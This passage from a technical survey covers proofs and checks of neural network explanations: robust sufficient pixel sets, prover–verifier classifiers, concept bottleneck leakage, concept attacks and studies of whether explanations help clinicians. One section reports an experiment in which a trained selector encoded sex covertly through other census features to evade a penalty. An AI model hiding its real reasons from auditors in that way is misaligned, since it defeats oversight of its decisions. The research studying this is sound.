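| Digits (MNIST) | 1.42% | 99.28% | 8.98% | 97.51% | 2.35% | 98.08% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 12.99% | 90.43% | 20.88% | 86.47% | 0.87% | 84.64% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 0.46% | 80.88% | 20.29% | 88.94% | 0.15% | 77.32% |

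For a digit, 1.42% of the image is about 11 pixels. The trained networks produced their sets in well under a millisecond, while SIS needed over four minutes per ImageNet photograph. Accuracy rose by 0.15 points for digits but fell by 1.96 points for CIFAR-10 and 4.7 points for ImageNet. Training also took longer, about 80 hours instead of 21 for ImageNet.

Text required much larger sets. On film reviews, the network kept 29% of the words when a fixed placeholder replaced the others, with a sufficiency rate of 98.05%, and 50% when random words replaced them, with a rate of 95.67%. On the sentence pairs that *e-SNLI* is based on, the sets contained 39% of the words with the placeholder and 54% with random words. Accuracy fell by less than one point in all four cases.

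### What the sufficiency rates measure

The paper tests robust sufficiency with an attack and does not prove it. An ablation in its appendix describes the rate as the share of test images that survive the robust mask under the same attack used in training. Any set that fails is insufficient because the attack has found a counterexample, but the attack can miss counterexamples, so some sets that pass may also be insufficient. The 99.28% for digits is therefore an upper limit on the share of sufficient sets in that test.

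The attack may well have missed many. The appendix gives ten steps of 0.01, so each pixel can move at most 0.1 from its random starting point, within a range 0.24 wide. The results for the post hoc methods look suspicious too. SIS held only 0.15% of each ImageNet photograph fixed, and an ordinary network kept its label for 77% of them although the attack could change everything else by up to 0.12. That would be remarkably stable for a network without special training. When Bassan, Elboher and colleagues tested Anchors against a strict definition of sufficiency, its sets passed for 25% of digits and 3% of small photographs, compared with 97.51% and 86.47% here. The networks and regions differed, but hardly enough to explain the whole gap.

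Another weakness of the comparison between methods is that Anchors and SIS explained networks trained only to classify, while the trained sets came from networks also trained to keep their labels under attack. Bassan, Eliav and Gur liken robust masking to adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked images to become more robust. The only difference is that in robust masking the attack leaves the pixels in S unchanged. If S contains 11 of 784 pixels, robust masking is almost ordinary adversarial training, and many labels might survive the attack with no pixels held fixed. The small sets may therefore partly reflect a more robust network. To separate this effect from that of the pixels in S, one could run the attack on the same network with S empty and measure how far the rate drops.

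Another result from the appendix supports this reading. When the researchers kept the selected pixels of a digit and turned all the others black, the network's label stayed the same for only 11.82% of the images, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. So the 11 pixels do not identify the digit by themselves. The rest of the image, which the attack could change only slightly, must still have contained most of the evidence.

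The size of a trained set is also a poor guide to how many features are needed to determine the label. On CIFAR-10, networks trained for changes of up to 0.01 selected 10.2% of the image, while networks trained for changes of up to 0.05 selected 0.91%. For any one network, a set that suffices against the larger changes also suffices against the smaller ones, so allowing larger changes can't make smaller sets possible. The difference must come from what each network learned.

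### A network proposes and a verifier checks

A verifier could replace the attack after training. The following scheme is an inference from the definitions, and its savings are calculated rather than measured.

Suppose the network labels a digit "7" and proposes 11 pixels as sufficient for that label. The verifier checks whether the label stays the same when those 11 are fixed and the other 773 vary within the region. If it proves that the label cannot change, the 11 pixels are a robust sufficient reason regardless of how the network chose them, because the guarantee depends only on the verifier.

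Proving that the set is minimal takes 11 more checks, each of which releases one pixel from the set and keeps the rest fixed. If the verifier finds a different label every time, the set is minimal. The checks don't need to remove several pixels at once, because adding pixels to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If a smaller part of the set sufficed, at least one of the sets with a single pixel removed would have passed.

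As in VeriX, one pass over the pixels is enough, even if some turn out to be unnecessary along the way. The total is therefore 12 checks, compared with 784 for a search that starts from the whole image, as VeriX's does.

The saving in time would be smaller than these numbers suggest, because many of VeriX's checks are easy ones early in the search, when only a few pixels may vary, while all 12 checks here let more than 98% of the image vary. Current verifiers can probably handle the digit network, which has only 192 hidden neurons. The ImageNet network has 50 layers, and they probably can't prove anything about it when nearly all of an image's pixels may change by up to 0.12.

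It makes sense to test the empty set first, because if it suffices, the proposed pixels were never needed. An attack should also come before each proof attempt, since it takes little compute and may refute the claim immediately.

If the verifier finds a counterexample to the proposed set, the explanation is false and the system should not show it as proved, though the label may still be correct. The network scores every pixel, not just the 11 it selected, so the program can add the pixels with the next-highest scores and check again. Because adding pixels never makes a sufficient set insufficient, a binary search can find the shortest sufficient list from the top of this ranking in about ten checks. If that list has 60 pixels, reducing it to a minimal set takes another 60 checks, or about 70 in total. The program can also save counterexamples for later training.

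If the sufficiency check times out, nobody knows whether the set suffices, so the system must not count it as a pass. Holding more pixels fixed shrinks the region and usually makes the problem easier, but it lengthens the explanation. If the larger sets time out as well, the system can report that the explanation withstood an attack but is unproven, or it can fall back on a cautious action such as slowing the car. A timeout in one of the minimality checks matters less, because the set still suffices if the program keeps that pixel.

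The verifier doesn't determine which of several minimal sets the network proposes, so a network could learn to propose whichever one people prefer. Training could keep an unwelcome feature such as skin tone out of a proved explanation, as the choice of search order can in VeriX.

### Training a prover to convince a checker

Interactive proofs are a general framework from theoretical computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim. Completeness here means the prover can convince the verifier of true claims, and soundness means no prover can convince it of false ones. Several groups have trained neural networks to act as the prover and verifier.

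*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses three networks or search programs. Merlin selects a few features of an image to help a classifier, Arthur, find the correct label. Morgana selects features of the same image to make Arthur output a wrong label. Arthur's input doesn't show which of the two selected the features, and Arthur may output "Don't know!".

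This setup discourages Merlin and Arthur from using a code. Suppose sea and sky appear equally often in pictures of boats and islands, and Merlin shows Arthur the sea for boats and the sky for islands. Morgana can then show the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur has to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to find features that distinguish boats from islands.

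The guarantee concerns precision. Take the features that Merlin selects from one image, then draw another image at random from those that contain the same features. Precision is the probability that the two images have the same true class, averaged over the first image. If Merlin fails to convey the correct class for at most a share ε_c of either class, and Morgana fools Arthur for at most a share ε_s, then

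precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. α measures how Morgana's and Merlin's success rates compare when they use the same features, so the guarantee is weaker when Morgana is weak. If the two classes are equally large, α = κ = 1, and both error rates are 5%, precision is at least 90%.

The quantity κ, which Wäldchen and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation, is harder to control. Suppose one class has six pictures, each of a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures, each of a different one of those fruits, and one picture of all six fish. Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, which fails only for the two pictures of six objects, out of 14 pictures in total. Yet each fish appears once in each class, so it provides no information about the class,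 and precision is only 50%. In this example κ is 6. With that value and the same 5% error rates as before, the guaranteed precision drops from 90% to 71%.

Wäldchen and colleagues can't confirm that κ is small for a real dataset, but they conjecture that a large κ would be hard for Merlin to exploit. On pairs of handwritten digits, the guarantee from the formula, with κ and α treated as small constants, never exceeded the measured precision, but it was much weaker when Merlin could show only a few pixels. The theory also covers only two classes.

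Their most relevant experiment is about hidden reasons. They trained a classifier on census records to accept only men, allowed Merlin to show one feature, and penalised him for showing sex. When Morgana had no influence on training, Merlin conveyed sex in code by showing education for men and working hours for women. When training also required Arthur to resist Morgana, Merlin went back to showing sex. With a heavier penalty he hid it, but accuracy fell to 45% and the discrimination stopped. This protection depended on the researchers having removed marital status and relationship from the records, because Merlin could otherwise convey sex through those features, which are correlated with it in the data.

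*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the design by having Merlin and Morgana select from a list of concepts that another network has extracted from the image, instead of selecting pixels. Researchers still measure completeness and soundness as rates on test data, so the guarantee is an average and does not cover each decision.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues aim for a guarantee about each answer. Their "Self-Proving" model outputs an answer and then has to prove it to a fixed verification program. They trained a transformer to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that its answer was right. To show that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6, for example, it is enough to check that 6 divides both and that 3 · 30 − 2 · 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore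 divides 6, so it can't be greater than 6.

As Amit and colleagues define it, a Self-Proving model gives a correct answer and a successful proof with high probability for a random input. Soundness is a stronger guarantee: it holds for every input and every model, because it is a property of the verification program. A badly trained model will often fail to prove its answers, but it can't get wrong ones accepted. Amit and colleagues also prove that their training method converges under certain assumptions.

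| Design | What checks the claim | What a successful check guarantees | Where the guarantee holds | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed set and verifier | neural network verifier | the label stays the same while the set is fixed | each input checked | the verifier is sound |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | trained classifier | the selected features are informative about the class | on average over the data | strong Morgana, small κ |
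| Self-Proving model | fixed program | the answer is correct | every input | a program can check correctness |

The last assumption rules out most image classification, where human perception is the standard for whether a label is correct. An image classifier could at most prove a claim about itself, such as that a certain set of pixels is enough to determine its output. In principle, it could learn to output the slopes that bound propagation needs, and a simple program could then check the proof without having to search for it.

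Another option is to train the checker as well. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) takes this approach and contrasts it with Self-Proving models, which rely on a hand-written verifier. A learned checker can handle tasks for which nobody can write one, but it is also a neural network and may have its own adversarial examples.

The checker can also be a person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies people who may make mistakes when reviewing an answer from an already trained language model. Classical soundness assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly, so it does not automatically protect a person who skips a step or misjudges one.

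## Justifications by named concepts, and how to check them

To get rules as readable as "redness exceeds 0.75" for a network that classifies photographs, engineers have to make the network first compute features such as redness, then compute the label from those features alone.

### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built networks with two stages. The first stage, g, turns an image x into a list of scores, one for each concept chosen in advance by people, such as "bone spurs" or "black wing". The second stage, f, computes the label from the scores, so the output is f(g(x)). An engineer can convert almost any classifier to this design by giving one layer one neuron per concept and adding a loss that trains each neuron to predict its concept. The training images need concept labels as well as class labels.

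Koh and colleagues compared several ways of training the stages. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and g learns separately. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's imperfect scores. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

L_label + λ · Σⱼ L_concept,j

where the sum runs over the concepts. If λ is small, the network can distort the concepts to get more labels right.

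The networks were tested on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists also use for grading. The other was to name the species in the photographs used for the bird network, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The knee column gives the root mean square error of the grade.

| Training | Knee grade: error | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts | Birds on new backgrounds: wrong species |
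|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | – | 62.7% |

The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy on the knees, but it reduced accuracy by a few points on the birds. For the last column, the researchers pasted the birds of each species onto that species' own type of background for training and onto a different type for testing. Species share concepts, so each concept had appeared on many backgrounds in training, which probably explains why the concept networks relied less on the background.

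A person can also correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact, she changes that score and the second stage computes a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded true ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, accuracy didn't rise much until several groups of concepts were corrected, and that simulation assumed an expert who never makes mistakes.

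This kind of justification constrains the label. A radiologist who changes the bone-spur score can change the grade, and sees immediately by how much. Deleting "red eyes" from the bird network's sentence does not change the predicted species. A change to the X-ray can affect the grade only by changing a score. The explanation-first networks of Camburu and colleagues had the same structure, but their intermediate step was free text, and nobody could adjust one reason while keeping the others fixed.

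### Leakage

The constraint applies to the scores, and a score can contain more information than its name suggests. Suppose the score for "black wing" is 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. A reader sees "black wing" for both, but the second stage can use the difference to tell them apart. Researchers call this leakage. Koh and colleagues found something like it when they trained a knee network jointly with a very small λ. Replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error, so the scores evidently encoded something other than the named concepts.

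Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how much of the accuracy on the bird photographs the concepts can explain. They trained classifiers only on the concepts annotators marked for each photograph. The best one identified the right species 37.5% of the time, while published concept networks exceed 70%. The gap is large, though 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling because the annotations are noisy.

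The training labels are part of the problem. To reduce annotation errors, Koh and colleagues used a majority vote that gave every photograph of a species the same list of concepts. Those lists match what annotators saw in the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. The mismatches often occur because the relevant part of the bird is out of view. A network that identified only visible concepts would therefore score about 82% against the lists. To reach the 97% that Koh and colleagues measured, a network must recognise the species in some other way and fill in its usual concepts.

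Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well a simple classifier could identify the species from a network's concept scores alone. The table includes a concept embedding model, a popular variant that represents each concept as a list of numbers and passes those lists to the second stage.

| Network | Concept labels used in training | Network's own accuracy | Recovered from scores | Recovered from scores rounded to yes or no |
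|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Bottleneck model | per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Embedding model | per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Bottleneck model | per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |

The embedding model gets up to 15 points of its accuracy from numbers that no user sees. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reports that yes-or-no concepts leak more than graded ones. That is hard to reconcile with the first two rows, where rounding removed information. With per-species labels, rounding makes hardly any difference, because each species has its own combination of yeses and noes, so the whole list identifies the species.

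Some of the repairs that Sinha and Zhang survey put the extra information in additional unnamed concepts or send it along a direct path from the image to the label. The named concepts then no longer have to carry that information, but the constraint is weaker. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that a direct path prevents a clean test of one concept's effect, since the path may carry the same evidence.

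### Concepts read from the wrong part of the image

A score can also be correct for the wrong reason. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) presents saliency maps for the concepts of wing pattern and leg colour that cover the whole bird. Saralajew and colleagues tested this more directly by blurring the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In the embedding model, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user would have seen a new label with practically the same concepts.

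This also undermines corrections. If the score for "curved beak" actually tracks the species, the second stage learns to use it as evidence of the species. When a person looks at the beak and corrects the score, the second stage still uses it that way, even though the score now describes the beak.

One repair is to compute each score from a small patch of the image, so that the evidence has a known location. With per-species labels, this greatly reduced the information about the species in the concept scores:

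| Area each score can draw on | Species recovered from scores | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 72% | 95.8% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 43% | 90.4% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 32% | 84.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 16% | 76.2% |

With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the scores carry about as much information as the human annotations. They show where the network found its evidence, but that can be the wrong place. The highest-scoring patch was close to the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the network mostly used the head for both. It could do this because the head identifies the species, and the species determines the list of concepts. Training on labels for each photograph changed these figures to 59% and 46%, though the figures for the tail and legs stayed below 10%.

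*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to locate concepts in medical images. The program encodes an image as a list of numbers from which the generator can rebuild it, shifts those numbers by varying amounts to strengthen or weaken one concept, and generates the altered images. The pixels that change consistently across small and large shifts mark where the concept is. The network predicts concepts about as well as its rivals, with an average F1 of 63% on skin lesions, equal to a method trained on human location marks, and 39% on chest X-rays, equal to an ordinary bottleneck. The paper supports its claim of better localisation with example images but no score. The highlighted area also depends on the correlations the generator has learned, because these affect which pixels it changes along with the concept.

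### Attacks that change the concepts and keep the label

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, searched for small changes to an image that change the concepts a model reports without changing its label. An erasure attack removes a concept from the report, an introduction attack adds one, and a confounding attack does both. In their knee example, the attack raises the score for bone spurs on the thigh bone but doesn't change the severity grade. A doctor who trusts the concepts might prescribe drugs or even surgery for a problem the patient doesn't have.

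They attacked up to 500 test images from each collection, excluding those where the network's label or concepts were already poor. The last column gives the overlap between the concept lists before and after a confounding attack, which is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Network and attack | Bird concepts erased | Knee concepts changed | Overlap of bird concept lists |
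|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, ordinary attack that ignores concepts | 1% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Joint training | 66% | 62% | 0.20 |
| Sequential training | 56% | 54% | 0.23 |
| Robust training | 23% | 1% | 0.54 |

Ordinary attacks rarely erase a chosen concept, so testing a network only with them would miss this weakness. An attack aimed at one concept can push its score below the threshold without changing the label, because the label depends on many scores together and the others can keep the total high enough. Joint training did worst, perhaps because it ties the concepts more closely to the label than to the visible evidence.

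The robust version trains on images altered by a program to make the concepts wrong, much as adversarial training does for labels. This helps a great deal, but a stronger attack might erase more than 23% of the bird concepts. *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) tests another defence with the same family of attacks, so its results are also evidence that the defence works, but not proof.

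Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, do give guarantees, but for the label. They used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. The noise goes into the numbers from which a generator produces the image. If the winning label gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up a share p_B, the vote cannot change within a distance of

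R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.13. In practice the program estimates the shares from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability. A second version guarantees the vote when up to a certain number of the generator's concepts flip. Neither guarantee covers the concepts that the classifier reports. Zhang and colleagues also compared bottlenecks with standard classifiers and found no general advantage in robustness. On birds, the bottleneck's label changed more often at every strength of perturbation, though only one of the differences was statistically significant.

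### Proving that the label and the explanation both stay the same

To rule out the attacks of Sinha and colleagues, a verifier would have to prove that

N(y) = N(x) and C(y) = C(x) for every y in the region

where C(x) is the list of concepts that the network reports for x, meaning those with scores above a threshold. The lists have to match exactly. If the proof only required the original concepts to remain, an attacker could still add a bone spur.

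Suppose a classifier scores a sign from 0 to 1 for being red, being octagonal and having the word "STOP" on it. It reports each concept whose score is above 0.5, and outputs "stop sign" if the three scores add up to more than 1.8. Changes within the region can raise or lower each score by up to 0.15.

| Sign | Red | Octagonal | "STOP" | Lowest total | Label | Reported concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
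| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.25 | invariant | invariant |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.95 | invariant | "octagonal" can disappear |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.65 | not invariant | invariant |

Sign B passes the usual test for invariance, although an attacker can remove "octagonal" from its justification. A proof about the label alone doesn't distinguish it from sign A. An attacker can change sign C's label without changing its concepts, because the second stage uses the exact scores. If that stage used only the yes-or-no values, a proof that the concepts stay the same would also prove that the label does.

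An ordinary verifier can attempt the joint proof because the concept scores are also outputs of the network. For the bird network, it would have to bound 112 concept scores as well as the margins over the 199 other species. The proof will correctly fail whenever a score starts close to the threshold, and a system could then mark that concept as uncertain.

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, proved stability for another kind of explanation, the gradient (the slope for each input) that saliency maps display. A proof that the label is stable does not show that the gradient is stable too, as the earlier example of bound propagation illustrates. The margin there was max(0, x) − 0.5x + 0.2, which never falls below 0.2, so the label never changes. But the margin's slope is 0.5 when x is positive and −0.5 when x is negative, so a tiny change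 in x across zero switches the explanation from "more of x favours a stop sign" to "more of x counts against it".

Their program passes ranges of values forwards through the network, as other verifiers do, and then backwards through the calculation of the gradient. The result is a range for each input's gradient that is certain to contain every value in the region. The ranges may be wider than necessary, so the method is sound but not complete. It costs only about as much as running the network four times. The width of each range, δᵢ, can also serve as a penalty in training:

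loss = L_label + α · Σᵢ δᵢ

If every δᵢ is zero, the gradient is constant and the network is linear throughout the region.

For a small digit network trained this way, Wicker and colleagues proved that no image could make the explanation resemble any of 20 target patterns in the corners of the image. For the digit networks, they also proved that the label stays fixed within certain regions. Where both proofs cover the same region, the explanation also stays within known bounds. Accuracy fell by about 2 points for every 0.01 added to the size of the training region, and by 3% and 5% on two sets of small medical images. On those medical images, they could prove almost nothing about networks without the special training. They chose the threshold for "resemble" by visual inspection. Even a stable gradient is a map of pixels that a reader has to interpret.

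### Rules about concepts

A verifier could also check whether the label and the concepts fit together. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, wrote such rules in a formal language. A typical one is

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

which means that whenever the network outputs "truck", wheels must be more strongly present in the image than ears.

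The researchers' classifier had learned only labels, so they took the concepts from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image or a caption into a list of 512 numbers. The researchers averaged the lists for several captions about wheels, then measured the strength of "wheels" in an image by how closely the image's list points in the same direction as that average. A linear map, fitted to training images, converts the output of the classifier's last hidden layer into CLIP's numbers.

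Both the label and the comparison of two concepts then reduce to linear inequalities in the 512 activations of that layer. A solver searches a region of activations for a point where the label is "truck" but ears are at least as strong as wheels, which takes seconds at most. If there is no such point, the rule holds throughout the region.

The difficulty was choosing the region. Mangal and colleagues first used a box that ran from the lowest to the highest value of each activation over all the images that the network labels "truck". They tried only rules that held for more than 95% of training images, but still found violations in this box. The rules held more often in smaller boxes around groups of similar images, and different rules held in different boxes. Every rule held in two of the 11 truck boxes, but each of those two contained just one point. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the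 rules hold only in small regions, and suspect that many violations involve activations that no real image would produce. Even a proved rule shows only that the wheels and the label go together in that box, not that the wheels led to the label.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose searching for violations instead of proving that none exist. They attach small linear classifiers for "red" and "octagonal" to a trained network's hidden layers, and write rules such as

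red ∧ octagonal ⇒ stop sign

An ordinary gradient-based attack can work on a rule if the rule has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. One way to calculate it is to use multiplication for "and" and 1 − a for "not a". If red is 0.9, octagonal 0.8 and stop sign 0.3, the rule that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign is violated to the degree 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.7, or about 0.5, and the attack changes the image to raise this number. An attack on the rule that anything not octagonal is not a stop sign can find an image that the network still labels "stop sign" but no longer labels "octagonal". This would not count as a success in an ordinary attack, which aims to change the "stop sign" label.

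This is a position paper without experiments, and its claim that such examples would be especially useful for retraining is a hypothesis. A violation doesn't show which part is at fault. If the network reports a red octagon but no stop sign, the label may be wrong, or the attack may have caused a false detection of "octagonal".

### What "octagonal" means to a verifier

The geometric definition of an octagon is exact, but it doesn't specify which arrays of pixels show one. A photographed sign may be tilted, blurred or half hidden by a branch, and engineers train networks for tasks like deciding whether it is still an octagon. All of these methods therefore rely on a learned component for the meaning of a concept, whether that is the bottleneck's own score, CLIP or a linear classifier on a hidden layer. Dankworth and Schwalbe doubt that CLIP separates a circle from an octagon precisely enough,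 but their own detectors are also learned.

A proof inherits the errors of the component that scores the concepts. Suppose the score for "octagonal" depends on the grey pole, as concepts for a bird's body came to depend on its head. For a round sign on a pole, a verifier might prove that the outputs "stop sign" and "octagonal" stay the same throughout the region. The proof would be valid even though the sign is neither octagonal nor a stop sign. A separately trained detector might expose the error, but the verifier would then have to analyze two networks.

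Free-form sentences are even harder to verify. A verifier could in principle prove that a generator writes exactly the same words for every image in a region, since each word, like a label, is chosen from a fixed list. But that calculation is far from feasible for current language models. Requiring identical words is also too strict, because "it is a red octagon" and "it has eight sides and is red" give the same reason. Allowing paraphrases would require another learned component to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning.

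A developer who needs a sentence with a guarantee can build it from a template instead. If a verifier has proved that the label "stop sign" and the concepts "red" and "octagonal" stay the same throughout the region, a program can print "stop sign, because it is red and octagonal", and that sentence will stay the same there too. The "because" again comes from the template, but in a bottleneck network the reader can test it by changing the score for "octagonal" and seeing whether the label changes.

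## Whether explanations help people catch errors

Most people who receive a justification read it, look at the input and decide whether to trust the label, without running a verifier or changing a concept score. This is probably the most common safety check on a classifier, but people use it for different jobs, and an explanation can help with one job and be useless for another. A radiologist needs to notice that the network is wrong about one patient. An engineer needs to notice that the network relies on grey poles, even if every label so far has been right. An aviation authority has to decide whether to approve the system.

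### Noticing one wrong label

People who see explanations often make more accurate decisions, but this doesn't show that they catch more of the network's errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier experiments in which explanations improved people's accuracy. In nearly all of them, the network alone was more accurate than the people it was helping. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51.1% right alone and 74.6% with help, while the network alone got 87.0%. Anything that made them agree with the network more often would have raised their score.

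Suppose a network chooses between two labels and is right for 84 of 100 images. People accept 90% of its right labels and 50% of its wrong ones, so they are right 83.6 times out of 100 on average. If explanations raise those rates to 95% and 65%, people's accuracy rises to 85.4%, but they also accept more wrong labels, 10.4 instead of 8.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the network were about equally accurate, so that blindly trusting the network would lose this advantage. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The network classified 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the test questions correctly. Some participants saw the network's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either words highlighted by LIME or, for the test questions, a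 short argument prepared by a person.

People helped by the network did better on all three tasks than people or the network alone, but explanations didn't help significantly more than confidence scores did. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with confidence scores alone and 88% with an added explanation of the predicted label. When the network was wrong, these explanations lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the law questions. They raised it by 5% on the book reviews, possibly because most of the network's mistakes there were obvious and participants had learned to be wary. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for the second most likely label when confidence was low, and replacing LIME's highlights with ones chosen by hand, but neither change significantly improved accuracy.

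Explanations worked better in studies where errors were easy to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find the correct one of four exits from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

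People who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions in mazes of 50 × 50 squares, but the path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25. Writing the same path out as "left, up, right" did not help at any size, presumably because it was too much work to follow. In a small extra test, the program coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and the 15 participants who saw this never accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each solved maze instead of one cent.

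These conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, which is not guaranteed when a sentence generator writes the explanations.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A path through a maze does this because it is slow to find but quick to check. A list of the features that influenced a network usually doesn't, since the person still has to solve the original problem. Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by this criterion. In the five cases where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did equally well without explanations. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld already knew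 the results when they classified the explanations, and they acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree.

If they are right, an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for catching errors. A path drawn through a maze helps a person check the exit even if the program found the exit some other way. Conversely, even a reason proved sufficient for the network's classification gives a doctor no evidence that the patient has the disease. "Because it has red eyes" helps someone who can see the bird and has a bird book, but "because it is a red octagon" helps hardly anyone, since a person who can see the octagon can already see the stop sign.

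Even when people can check an explanation, the check may only be able to confirm an answer, not refute it. Suppose a network picks the exit of a maze and draws a path to justify its choice. A legal path proves that the exit is right, but the exit could still be right if the path goes through a wall, since another route may lead there.

### Explanations in medicine

Doctors can rarely check a diagnosis as quickly as a path through a maze, and wrong advice influences them strongly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These results suggest how strong an influence explanations would have to counteract,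 though the experiment did not test explanations.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two studies that tested explanations. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result outside medicine. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident and less likely to ask follow-up questions, which might have revealed a mistake.

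The most favourable recent result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a scan and a short description. One group had no help. The other groups saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

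Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table gives the share of cases in which the radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's or, when the model gave a list, the first diagnosis on it.

| Output shown | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
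|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

These figures only weakly support the conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with an argument as without one. The clearest gain over the bare diagnosis was for right diagnoses with a wrong explanation, which 94.0% accepted. That is good for patients, but it suggests that radiologists either missed the errors in the argument or ignored them. The list of five protected against errors much less well, perhaps because a long list looks complete.

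Part of the improvement came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this difference. But it had no significant effect among the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the model's support made the most difference.

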